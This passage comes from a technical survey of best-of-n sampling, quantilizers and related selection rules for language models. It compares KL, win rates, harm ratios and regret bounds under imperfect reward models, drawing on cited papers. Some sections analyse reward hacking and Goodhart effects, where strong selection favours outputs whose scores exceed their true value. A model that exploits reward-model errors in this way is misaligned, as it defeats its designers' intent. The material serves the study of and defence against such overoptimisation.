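Atoms, which are single outputs with positive probability, lower the win rate of best-of-n as well as its KL. Beirami and colleagues proved that the win rate against a fresh sample from the base distribution is at most n/(n+1) for any base. If no two outputs have the same score, the win rate falls short of this bound by at most (n−1)/2 times the probability that two independent base samples are identical. For a fair coin where heads scores higher, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because a fresh toss lands heads half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

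One conjecture is that best-of-n on a base with atoms (scores that have positive probability) never has a higher win rate than the atomless curve gives at the same true KL. A fair coin is consistent with this. With ties counted as half a win, its win rate approaches 75% as n grows and the KL approaches 0.693 nats, while best-of-3 on an atomless base reaches 75% at 0.432 nats.

All these figures are win rates against the base model. Public leaderboards often measure win rates against a fixed strong model such as GPT-4, where n/(n+1) does not apply.

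### Threshold sampling

Beirami and colleagues also compared best-of-n with threshold sampling, which they call rewind-and-repeat. This method draws samples until one's score reaches a fixed threshold. If a base sample reaches the threshold with probability w, the KL is log(1/w) and the win rate against a fresh base sample is 1 − w/2. These are the quantilizer's formulas with w in place of q, but they remain exact when there are atoms and ties. The fresh sample either misses the threshold and loses, or reaches it and has an even chance because it then has the same distribution as the method's output.

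The number of draws gives an estimate of the KL without any of the model's probabilities. If the sampler stops at draw M, the estimate is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1),

or zero if the first draw succeeds. The term 1/i appears whenever the first i draws all fail, which happens with probability (1−w)^i. The average estimate is therefore the sum of (1−w)^i / i over all i, which is the power series for log(1/w). A single run is a noisy guide, with a standard deviation of up to 1.28 nats, but averaging removes the error because the estimator has no bias.

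One of the paper's examples is a base with three outputs, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Against a fresh sample, these outputs win 15%, 60% and 95% of the time. (The paper gives 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, but with these values the base would have a win rate of 63.5% against itself rather than 50%.) Threshold sampling can reject nothing, reject the worst output, or accept only the best. The table compares rejecting the worst output with best-of-3 and with the rule that has the highest win rate at the KL of best-of-3.

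| Rule | Worst output | Middle output | Best output | KL in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold sampling, worst output rejected | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.357 | 65.0% |
| Best-of-3 | 2.7% | 70.2% | 27.1% | 0.315 | 68.3% |
| Exponential tilting on win rate | 6.2% | 59.9% | 33.9% | 0.315 | 69.1% |

Best-of-3 has a higher win rate than threshold sampling at a lower KL. It returns the best output less often than the optimum does, and the worst output less than half as often, but their win rates differ by less than a point. Rules can therefore have almost the same win rate at a given KL while returning quite different outputs.

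Threshold sampling takes less computation than best-of-n to reach the same KL or win rate. It needs 1/q draws on average, while best-of-n always needs n. At a KL of 1.403 nats, that is an average of 4.1 draws for threshold sampling and 10 for best-of-n. To match best-of-10's win rate, threshold sampling needs 5.5 draws on average, and with an average of 10 draws it wins 95% of the time. Beirami and colleagues therefore recommend best-of-n for the most reward per nat and threshold sampling for the most reward per unit of computation.

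Threshold sampling takes an unpredictable number of draws, and at q = 0.246 about 6% of runs take more than ten. It also saves computation only by checking each draw before making the next, whereas best-of-n can draw all its samples in parallel.

The threshold for a given q also varies by prompt. Suppose a fixed threshold accepts half of the base samples on one prompt and 5% on another. The average KL is 1.84 nats and the average win rate is 86%. A quantilizer with q = 0.158 on both prompts has the same average KL but wins 92% of the time. A fixed threshold is therefore a poor substitute for a quantilizer across varied prompts if the goal is a high win rate per nat.

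### Why best-of-n is close to the optimum

A formula for the KL from the base does not reveal how close best-of-n is to exponential tilting, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) adds that best-of-n is not, in general, the optimum of the usual penalised objective, which uses the raw score. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, identified a score for which it is the optimum. Rewriting the density of best-of-n as

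n · u^(n−1) = n · e^((n−1) · log u)

shows that best-of-n is exponential tilting on the log of the rank, with a penalty of β = 1/(n−1) per nat. The number of samples therefore sets the strength of an implicit KL penalty. With atoms, Sessa and colleagues add a correction term to the log of the rank.

The rule with the highest win rate at a given KL tilts on the rank u itself, while best-of-n tilts on log u. Most winners of best-of-n are near the top of the interval, where log u is almost a straight line, so the two rules nearly coincide. They differ most at n = 2, where the density of best-of-n rises from 0 to 2 and the optimal density rises from 0.26 to 2.55. Because log u falls steeply towards the lowest ranks, best-of-n returns both the worst and the very best outputs less often than the optimal rule. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n more robust to errors in the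 score.

A lemma in Yang, Salamatian and colleagues' *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that if a rule has the same KL from the base as exponential tilting but an average score lower by ε, its KL from the tilted distribution is exactly ε/β. With rank as the score, best-of-10 is 0.005 nats from the optimal (tilted) distribution, while the quantilizer with the same KL from the base is 0.36 nats away because of its sharp cutoff.

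Near-optimality in this sense is useful only if KL captures the behaviour that designers want to preserve. Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model to imitate best-of-8 on dialogue and summarisation, and compared it with models trained by other preference methods. Some of the other models reached similar win rates but wrote responses almost twice as long, a change that the estimated KL did not reflect. The problem is less serious for rules that use only the rank of each response's score, because they can lengthen responses only if longer responses tend to score higher.

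### Average scores

Win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning output is, so best-of-n can be nearly optimal for win rate while falling well short of the highest possible average score. The next table gives average scores for three score distributions, all at the KL of best-of-10. Exponential tilting on the score gives the highest possible average at that KL.

| Scores under the base | Base average | Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | Best-of-10 | Highest possible |
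|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 3.71 |

When scores are exponentially distributed, a few outputs score far above the rest, so strongly favouring them can raise the average score. At equal KL, best-of-10 achieves 71% of the maximum possible gain over the base, and the quantilizer achieves 52%. When scores are uniformly distributed, the figures are almost 100% and 92%.

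Balasundaram and Rameshwar determined when best-of-n is exactly optimal for average score. If no two samples tie, this happens only when the scores have a fixed maximum and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution with a scale set by n and β. The score is then the log of the rank, apart from a change of units. Few reward models are likely to produce scores with this distribution, so the win-rate result is not a reliable guide for designers who care about the size of a score.

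The quantilizer does better than best-of-n at equal KL when an answer only has to clear a cutoff. Suppose a reward model gives answers many different scores, but all answers in the top 24.6% are equally useful and the rest are useless. The quantilizer that samples from this top 24.6% always returns a useful answer, while best-of-10, which has about the same KL, does so 94.1% of the time. No rule can always return a useful answer with a KL below the quantilizer's log(1/0.246) nats.

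If the score is only pass or fail, the two rules can be identical. In the earlier example where 20% of programs pass their tests, best-of-4 has a pass rate of 59.0%. A quantilizer with q = 0.339 that treats tied programs alike gives every program the same probability as best-of-4 does, so its pass rate and KL are also the same. The atomless matching rule would give q = 0.529, which makes the quantilizer too weak to match best-of-4.

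These comparisons treat the score itself as the goal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, studied the win rate in true value when samples are selected by a learned score. They measured the score's error by how often it ranks two base samples differently from the true value. They proved that if this error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for the true win rate, both in the quality it reaches and in the number of samples it needs.

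Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal. According to Sriraman and Block, this does not contradict their own result, because Huang and colleagues measured the average true value and assumed a small squared error in the score. Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because people usually supply comparisons, which do not fix a numerical scale. This argument is good for conversation and creative writing but weaker where the size of a gain or loss matters, as with money or injuries.

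Their result depends on the choice of n. Suppose a reward model ranks outputs perfectly except that it places the worst 1% at the very top. This model disagrees with the true value on only about 2% of pairs. The true win rate of best-of-n rises to 82% at n = 9, then falls to 37% by n = 100 because large batches usually contain a misplaced output. Sriraman and Block propose a regularised version of best-of-n whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

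### Long outputs

Yang and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that best-of-n and exponential tilting become equivalent for long outputs, even when the goal is to maximise the raw score. The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the model draws each token independently from the same distribution and that the score is a sum of fixed amounts for the individual tokens. If the output has m tokens and n = e^(mδ), where δ is the KL allowed per token, the KL between the two distributions, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

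The number of samples also has to grow exponentially with the answer's length. For a 200-token answer at δ = 0.1, n is about 485 million. At n = 64, the same answer has a budget of only 0.02 nats per token.

In 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar removed the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens. They assumed that the score is a sum of terms that each depend on a short stretch of text. They reached the same conclusion, again for the KL per token and with n = e^(mδ). Their assumption about the model is much closer to how language models work, but their assumption about the score is still restrictive, because a reward model that judges whether an argument is coherent does not add up local scores.

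Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that the two distributions must be close in KL, but their theorem is weaker. A total KL that grew with the square root of the length would be consistent with the theorem and could reach 100 nats at 10,000 tokens.

A quantilizer with q = e^(−mδ) has KL at most mδ. For long outputs under these assumptions, the lowest score per token in the top fraction q is almost the same as the average under exponential tilting, so every output the quantilizer returns scores at least about that much per token. The lemma about shortfalls then implies that the quantilizer's KL per token from exponential tilting also goes to zero. The asymptotic theorems therefore give no reason to prefer best-of-n to a quantilizer, because the differences between them at equal KL become negligible when divided by the length.

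Small simulations support best-of-n more directly. Yang and colleagues generated random base distributions and scores, and compared best-of-n with exponential tilting at the same KL from the base distribution. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL between the two resulting distributions never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. But random scores rarely include a few extreme values, so these tests probably miss the cases where best-of-n does worst.

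### Best-of-n as a quantilizer with a random q

Best-of-n is exactly a quantilizer whose q changes from run to run, with the second-best draw setting the cutoff. If we know only that the runner-up has rank v, the winner could be any base sample that ranks above v, so its rank is spread evenly between v and 1. A quantilizer with q = 1 − v has the same distribution.

A short calculation confirms this. The runner-up's rank v has density n(n−1) · v^(n−2) · (1−v), and a quantilizer with cutoff v has density 1/(1−v) above v. Multiplying the two and integrating over all v below u gives n · u^(n−1), the density of best-of-n at u.

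The n ranks divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average. The top two gaps lie above the runner-up, so the mean of q is 2/(n+1). For best-of-10 the mean is 0.182, but q ranges from 0.05 to 0.34 in about four runs out of five. Each run has a sharp cutoff, and averaging over the cutoffs produces the smooth curve of best-of-n.

Any average under best-of-n, whether of the score, the pass rate or a cost function, is therefore the average of the quantilizer's results over this distribution of q. A designer could run best-of-n by drawing q from the distribution and then using threshold sampling with that q, but this would still take exactly n draws on average. Threshold sampling needs fewer draws at equal KL only because it keeps q fixed.

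KL does not average in the same way. For best-of-10, the mean of log(1/q) is 1.929 nats, but the KL is 1.403. The difference of 0.526 nats is the mutual information between the winner's rank and the runner-up's. As n grows, it approaches 0.577 nats, the limit that Dytso and colleagues found for the dependence between the two largest values in a sample.

No value of q makes a quantilizer reproduce best-of-n, because best-of-n's density is a curve and a quantilizer's is a step. The best q to use as a substitute depends on which property of best-of-n the designer wants to keep.

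| Property of best-of-10 to reproduce | Required q | Quantilizer's KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.246 | 1.403 |
| Win rate | 0.182 | 1.705 |
| Average score, normal scores | 0.155 | 1.87 |
| Average score, exponential scores | 0.145 | 1.93 |
| Average number of draws | 0.100 | 2.303 |

A quantilizer and a best-of-n sampler that have equal KL after one round also have different KLs after a second round on their own outputs. Sessa and colleagues note that applying best-of-n twice is the same as applying best-of-n² once, and they use this to train a model through repeated small rounds of selection. Two rounds of best-of-10 amount to best-of-100, with a KL of 3.615 nats. The quantilizer that matches best-of-10 in KL keeps the top 24.6% of outputs in each round. After two rounds it keeps the top 6.0% of the base outputs, with a KL of 2.805 nats, which is 0.81 nats lower than best-of-100.

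## 2024–2026: Harm allowed at equal KL

Two rules with the same KL can allow very different amounts of harm, because the cap on expected harm depends on the most each rule can multiply an outcome's probability. At 1.403 nats, a quantilizer makes any outcome at most 4.07 times as likely as under the base distribution, and best-of-10 makes it at most 10 times as likely. An arbitrary distribution with the same KL can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 13%.

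### Worst cases at 1.403 nats

If the base distribution is atomless and there are no ties, a quantilizer's KL is the log of its largest density ratio to the base, so a KL of 1.403 nats gives a largest ratio of e^1.403, or about 4.07.

The density of best-of-10 on the rank interval is 10u^9, which peaks at 10 at the top rank, so best-of-10 can make harmful outputs at most 10 times as likely as they are under the base distribution. Counting draws gives the same limit. Best-of-10 can return a harmful output only if at least one of its ten draws is harmful, which has probability at most 10p if harmful outputs have base probability p.

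For an arbitrary distribution, suppose an event has base probability p and the new distribution raises it to P. The KL is smallest when every outcome in the event rises by the same factor and every other outcome falls by the same factor, which gives

KL = P · log(P/p) + (1−P) · log((1−P)/(1−p)).

With p at one in a million and P = 0.1294, the first term is 1.523 nats and the second is −0.121 nats, which add up to 1.403 nats apart from rounding. The event becomes 129,400 times as likely. The same KL could raise a one-in-a-billion event to a probability of 8%.

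Ordinary methods can also have very large ratios. For several rules with a KL of 1.403 nats, the next table gives the chance of returning an output from the highest-scoring millionth.

| Rule | Chance of returning a top-millionth output |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 0.0004% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.0010% |
| Exponential tilting, scores spread evenly | 0.0011% |
| Exponential tilting, normal scores | 0.10% |
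| Exponential tilting, exponential scores | 2.4% |
| Distribution that favours these outputs as much as possible | 12.9% |

Exponential tilting is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. If the top-scoring outputs are the dangerous ones, limiting only the KL of a trained model may give far less protection than using best-of-10 at the same KL.

Best-of-n and threshold sampling have small ratios because they return one of their own draws. If such a rule makes m draws on average, an average of mp of them are harmful, so it returns a harmful output with probability at most mp. The ratio is therefore at most m, the average number of draws. Sampling from the last distribution in the table this way would take at least 129,000 draws on average. Wahi makes the same point qualitatively, noting that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws.

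A rule with a KL of K nats must have a largest ratio of at least e^K, because KL is the average log of the ratio and an average cannot exceed the maximum. On an atomless base without ties, the quantilizer's largest ratio is exactly e^K, so it has the smallest possible worst case at its KL. At the same KL, the worst case for best-of-n is larger by a factor of e^((n−1)/n), which is less than 2.72.

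However, some harms are more likely under the quantilizer than under best-of-n at the same KL divergence. At 1.403 nats, best-of-10 has the larger ratio in the top 9.5% of ranks, and the quantilizer has the larger ratio from there down to its cutoff at rank 0.754. The quantilizer makes any harm above its cutoff 4.07 times as likely. Best-of-10 makes harm spread evenly over the top 5% 8.0 times as likely, and harm spread evenly over ranks 0.754 to 0.905 about twice as likely.

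### The ranking depends on what is held equal

Suppose a designer requires that no kind of harm rise more than tenfold. That allows best-of-10 or a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Of these two, the quantilizer has the higher win rate, although best-of-10 has a higher win rate than a quantilizer with the same KL.

| | Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL in nats | 1.403 | 1.403 | 2.303 |
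| Largest ratio | 4.07 | 10 | 10 |
| Win rate | 87.7% | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| Average score, normal scores | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| Average score, exponential scores | 2.40 | 2.93 | 3.30 |
| Average number of draws | 4.07 | 10 | 10 |

Best-of-10 reaches the tenfold limit only at the very top, so it selects less than the limit allows. This is why its KL is lower, but under a cap on cost, the lower KL provides no extra protection in the worst case.

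The two rules in the right-hand columns also make the same number of draws on average, so the quantilizer's higher win rate under the cap takes no extra computation.

### Rényi divergences

Rényi divergences are a family of measures that includes KL and the largest log ratio. For a positive order α other than 1, the definition is

D_α(P‖B) = 1/(α−1) · log Σ P(x)^α · B(x)^(1−α).

The divergence approaches KL as α approaches 1, and it never decreases as α increases. Higher orders give more weight to the outputs with the largest ratios, and as α grows without limit, the divergence approaches the log of the largest ratio.

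In terms of ranks, the sum is the integral of g(u)^α. For an atomless quantilizer without ties, this equals q · (1/q)^α = (1/q)^(α−1). Taking the log and dividing by α − 1 gives log(1/q) at every order.

For best-of-n the integral is n^α/(α(n−1) + 1), so

D_α = [α · log n − log(α(n−1) + 1)]/(α−1),

which rises with the order towards log n. Mroueh gives this formula as an upper bound for any base that meets the assumptions of the KL bound, along with bounds for several other measures. The next table compares the two rules at a KL of 1.403 nats on an atomless base.

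| Measure | Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi, order 0.5 | 1.403 | 1.107 |
| KL (order 1) | 1.403 | 1.403 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.403 | 1.661 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 1.403 | 2.057 |
| Log of the largest ratio | 1.403 | 2.303 |
| Chi-squared, the base average of (ratio − 1)² | 3.07 | 4.26 |
| Hellinger, the base average of (1 − √ratio)² | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| Total variation | 0.754 | 0.697 |
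| KL with the base first | infinite | 6.697 |

The two rules agree at order 1 because their KLs are equal in this example. Above order 1, best-of-10 is further from the base because a few of its outputs have large ratios. Below order 1, the quantilizer is further from the base because it excludes three quarters of the base outputs.

This difference is most extreme in the last row, where the quantilizer's reversed KL is infinite because it excludes some outputs entirely. Best-of-10 has a finite reversed KL (n − 1 − log n), but this value can exaggerate how much of the base it preserves. The quantilizer excludes about the lower three quarters of outputs, and best-of-10 returns one of these in only 5.9% of runs. The difference matters mainly when some low-scoring outputs have a large hidden benefit, since the quantilizer never returns them.

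### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove their result about heavy-tailed errors by taking a very high threshold and slightly raising the chance that a score exceeds it. As the threshold rises, the KL can shrink towards zero while the average score grows without limit.

Suppose the chance that a base score exceeds t is 1/t², for t of 1 or more. The average score is then 2, and one output in a trillion scores above a million. Raising that chance to one in 10,000 requires a KL divergence of only 0.0017 nats but adds about 200 to the average score. If true values are bounded, their average barely changes, because this affects only one output in 10,000. With exponentially distributed scores, the same KL divergence could raise the average score by at most 0.06.

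This construction makes the favoured outputs 100 million times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with a KL of 0.0017 nats could make them at most 1.0017 times as likely. Capping this ratio therefore rules out the construction, but it does not ensure that selection improves the true value.

Kwa and colleagues also study a rule that returns a random output from those scoring above a threshold, which is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. They assume that the score is the true value plus an independent error whose tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's. As the threshold rises, the average true value then returns to its level under the base, because an extreme score becomes evidence of a large error rather than a good output.

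In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) extend this analysis to best-of-n for bounded true values. With independent normal errors, more selection keeps helping. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value eventually returns to the base level. They also show that even normal errors can make strong selection worse than random choice if the errors are largest for bad outputs.

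The next table illustrates all four cases. Half of the base outputs are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The score is the true value plus an error. Each entry is the share of returned outputs that are good.

| Distribution of errors | Best-of-10 | q = 0.246 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 83% | 79% | 95% | 99% |
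| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed, exceeding t with probability 1/t² | 68% | 72% | 55% | 50.5% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones | 47% | 57% | 4% | almost 0% |

The first two columns have equal KLs, but which rule does better depends on the errors. Best-of-10 does better in the first row because the highest scores there are the most reliable. In the last two rows, the highest scores are less reliable, and the quantilizer does better because it favours them less strongly.

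In the heavy-tailed row, strong selection loses its benefit, and the share of bad outputs returns to the base's 50% but never exceeds it. In the last row, strong selection nearly doubles the share of bad outputs. The quantilizer's bound on harm allows this, because any q of 0.5 or less permits the 50% risk to double.

Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models, using random token sequences and text from a chat model, and found scores largely consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would give a KL of 13.35 nats but raise the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of true value, and in these models they probably are not.

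Gui, Shao and colleagues measured the true value of high-scoring outputs. They used 13 reward models and existing sets of 32 answers per prompt, from five tasks where answers can be checked. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer, so a quantilizer with q = 0.125 would have done worse than random choice. In three of those six, accuracy fell as soon as n exceeded 1, and best-of-32 was 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate than a single answer.

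Tests at small n can miss errors that appear only at larger n. If the least reliable outputs are the top-ranked fraction δ, best-of-n selects one of them with probability at most nδ. An error confined to the top 0.1% affects at most 3.2% of best-of-32 runs but 63% of best-of-1,000 runs.

### Guarantees when the average error is small

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how much true value is lost when selection uses an imperfect score. They measure the score's error by s, the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true value under the base. A selection rule's regret is how far its average true value falls short of that of a better policy, called the comparator.

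The achievable regret depends on the comparator's coverage C, its average probability ratio to the base. A large C means the comparator relies on outputs the base rarely produces. Huang and colleagues prove that when C is at least 16, no method can guarantee regret below s√C/4 on every problem.

For best-of-n, they prove an upper bound on regret that is, apart from a constant factor,

R · C · log(R/s)/n + s√n,

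where R is the largest possible true value. The first term falls as n grows, because more draws make it easier to find outputs as good as the comparator's. The second rises because best-of-n increasingly selects outputs whose scores are too high.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality explains the second term. Under any selection rule, the average size of the error is at most s times the square root of the rule's coverage. Coverage is e raised to the order-2 Rényi divergence, so rules with equal KL can have different error bounds. The bound is 2.02s for a quantilizer with q = 0.246, 2.29s for best-of-10 and 3.16s for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

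With the best choice of n, the guaranteed regret of best-of-n shrinks in proportion to s^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that it cannot shrink faster in general. Making the error 1,000 times smaller improves the guarantee for best-of-n only 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for the best possible guarantee.

Best-of-n does better if the comparator makes no output more than M times as likely as the base does. With a suitable n, best-of-n's regret is then at most about s√(M · log(R/s)). Taylor's optimality theorem gives a similar bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The quantilizer's average score is at least as high as the comparator's, and each one's average score differs from its average true value by at most s√M, so the quantilizer's regret is at most 2s√M.

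Huang and colleagues propose another rule, InferenceTimePessimism, to match the general lower bound up to a constant. It multiplies each output's base probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ, and chooses λ so that the resulting probabilities sum to 1. Above the cutoff, this factor rises linearly with the score, whereas a quantilizer's is constant and exponential tilting's grows exponentially. With β fixed, extra draws do not weaken the guarantee.

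They tested the rule on school mathematics, advanced mathematics and multiple-choice questions, drawing 20,000 answers per prompt. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while their rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and their rule by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours their rule, because they tuned β but kept n at 8,192.

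Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this rule is too conservative in practice because it penalises unusual answers whether or not their scores are wrong. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the network predicts its features poorly.

With the ordinary score, best-of-n accuracy on the same school mathematics test peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at n = 512, compared with 81.1% for the adjusted score at that n. The KL formula gives 5.24 nats for best-of-512 with either score, although accuracy differs by almost ten percentage points.

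### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, which picks one of n draws with probability proportional to e^(score/β), lets a designer weaken the selection without changing n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that it approaches exponential tilting as n grows. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL of exponential tilting from soft best-of-n is at most

sinh(1/(2β))²/n,

where sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. At β = 0.25 and n = 64, the bound is 0.21 nats. At β = 0.1, it is 86 nats, so it says almost nothing about strong selection with 64 draws.

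The paper also gives an example where ordinary best-of-n falls well short of the optimum. Three outputs have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has an average score of 0.42 at a KL of 1.23 nats, while exponential tilting averages 0.53 at the same KL. Tilting makes the top output 12.4 times as likely as under the base, compared with 8.0 times for best-of-10. If the top output were harmful, tilting would therefore do more harm than best-of-10, despite its higher average score.

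Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL of soft best-of-n from the base is at most

log( n/(1 + (n−1) · e^(−1/β)) ).

The quantity inside the logarithm also caps the probability ratio. An output's ratio is n times its chance of being selected once drawn, which is highest when the output scores 1 and the other samples all score 0. With n = 10 and β = 0.5, the ratio is at most 4.5, less than half the limit for ordinary best-of-10. As β approaches zero, the KL bound rises to log n.

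Aminian and colleagues also bound regret. Their bound for best-of-n depends on the largest error on any output, while their bound for soft best-of-n uses a weighted average of squared errors, which can be much smaller. Both bounds also include a factor equal to the inverse square root of the base probability of the top-scoring output. For a text with a base probability of 10^(−20), this factor is ten billion, so the bounds are too loose to be useful for long answers unless the errors are almost zero.

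Their experiment gives more practical support. A language model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and another language model judged how harmless the answers were. With a weak reward model, best-of-n answers became less harmless at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. The effect was small, with scores ranging only from about 0.48 to 0.52.

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, implement soft best-of-n by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and keeping the highest result. They show that if the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the right amount of noise gives a regret within a constant factor of Huang and colleagues' lower bound. The number of draws needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with R/β, and they estimate that it must exceed about 10,000 when R = 5 and β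 = 1.

The best-of-Poisson rule in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of draws instead. It makes one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of further draws with mean λ, which gives a density of (λu + 1) · e^(λ(u−1)) at rank u. The largest ratio is λ + 1, the average number of draws, and it occurs only at the top rank, as in ordinary best-of-n.

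### Penalising ratios above a cap

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block proposed a regularised version of best-of-n that penalises large probability ratios directly. The penalty is the average amount, under the base, by which the ratio exceeds a chosen cap M. The rule maximises the average score minus R times this penalty, where scores lie between 0 and R. Moving a unit of probability above the cap lowers this objective by R through the penalty and raises the average score by at most R, so exceeding the cap never gives a net benefit.

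They prove that the solution is the base distribution restricted to outputs at or above a threshold, chosen so that a fraction 1/M of the base meets it. This is by definition a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They do not cite Taylor, whose optimality theorem covers the same cap. Their statement assumes that some threshold accepts exactly 1/M of the base, which may be impossible with atoms or ties.

A finite-sample approximation of the quantilizer draws N outputs and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 100 and M = 10, it picks from the best ten of 100. No output's probability can exceed M times its base probability, so the cap on expected harm still holds exactly. The approximation's win rate, measured by the score, is 94.6%, compared with 95% for the exact quantilizer and 90.9% for best-of-10. It needs 100 draws, whereas threshold sampling would need ten on average.

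The guarantee, like their result for best-of-n, concerns the win rate in true value. If the score misranks a fraction e of pairs of base samples, the regret is at most, up to constant factors,

(the comparator's own penalty at cap M) + M · e + 1/N.

The corresponding bound for best-of-n has an error term that grows with n. Separating M from N therefore lets a designer make more draws without increasing exposure to errors. Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have many times the regret of their rule when the goal is a high win rate. Their paper contains no experiments.

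The previous section's reward model, which ranks the worst 1% of outputs highest, shows how much the choice of M matters. The next table gives true win rates for that model and for one that misranks only 0.1%.

| Misplaced outputs | n | Best-of-n | Quantilizer with equal KL | Quantilizer with equal largest ratio, q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 90.0% | 87.4% | 94.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 82.3% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
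| 1% | 100 | 36.6% | 62.5% | 0.5% |

When few outputs are misplaced, best-of-10 still beats the quantilizer with equal KL. With ten times as many misplaced outputs, the quantilizer does better because it gives less weight to the highest-scoring outputs. At n = 100, the quantilizer with the same largest ratio as best-of-n fails almost completely, because its top 1% consists entirely of misplaced outputs. Its ratio never exceeds the cap of 100, and extra draws would not help. To avoid this failure, a designer would have to choose M well below 100, which requires some idea of how many of the highest scores are wrong.
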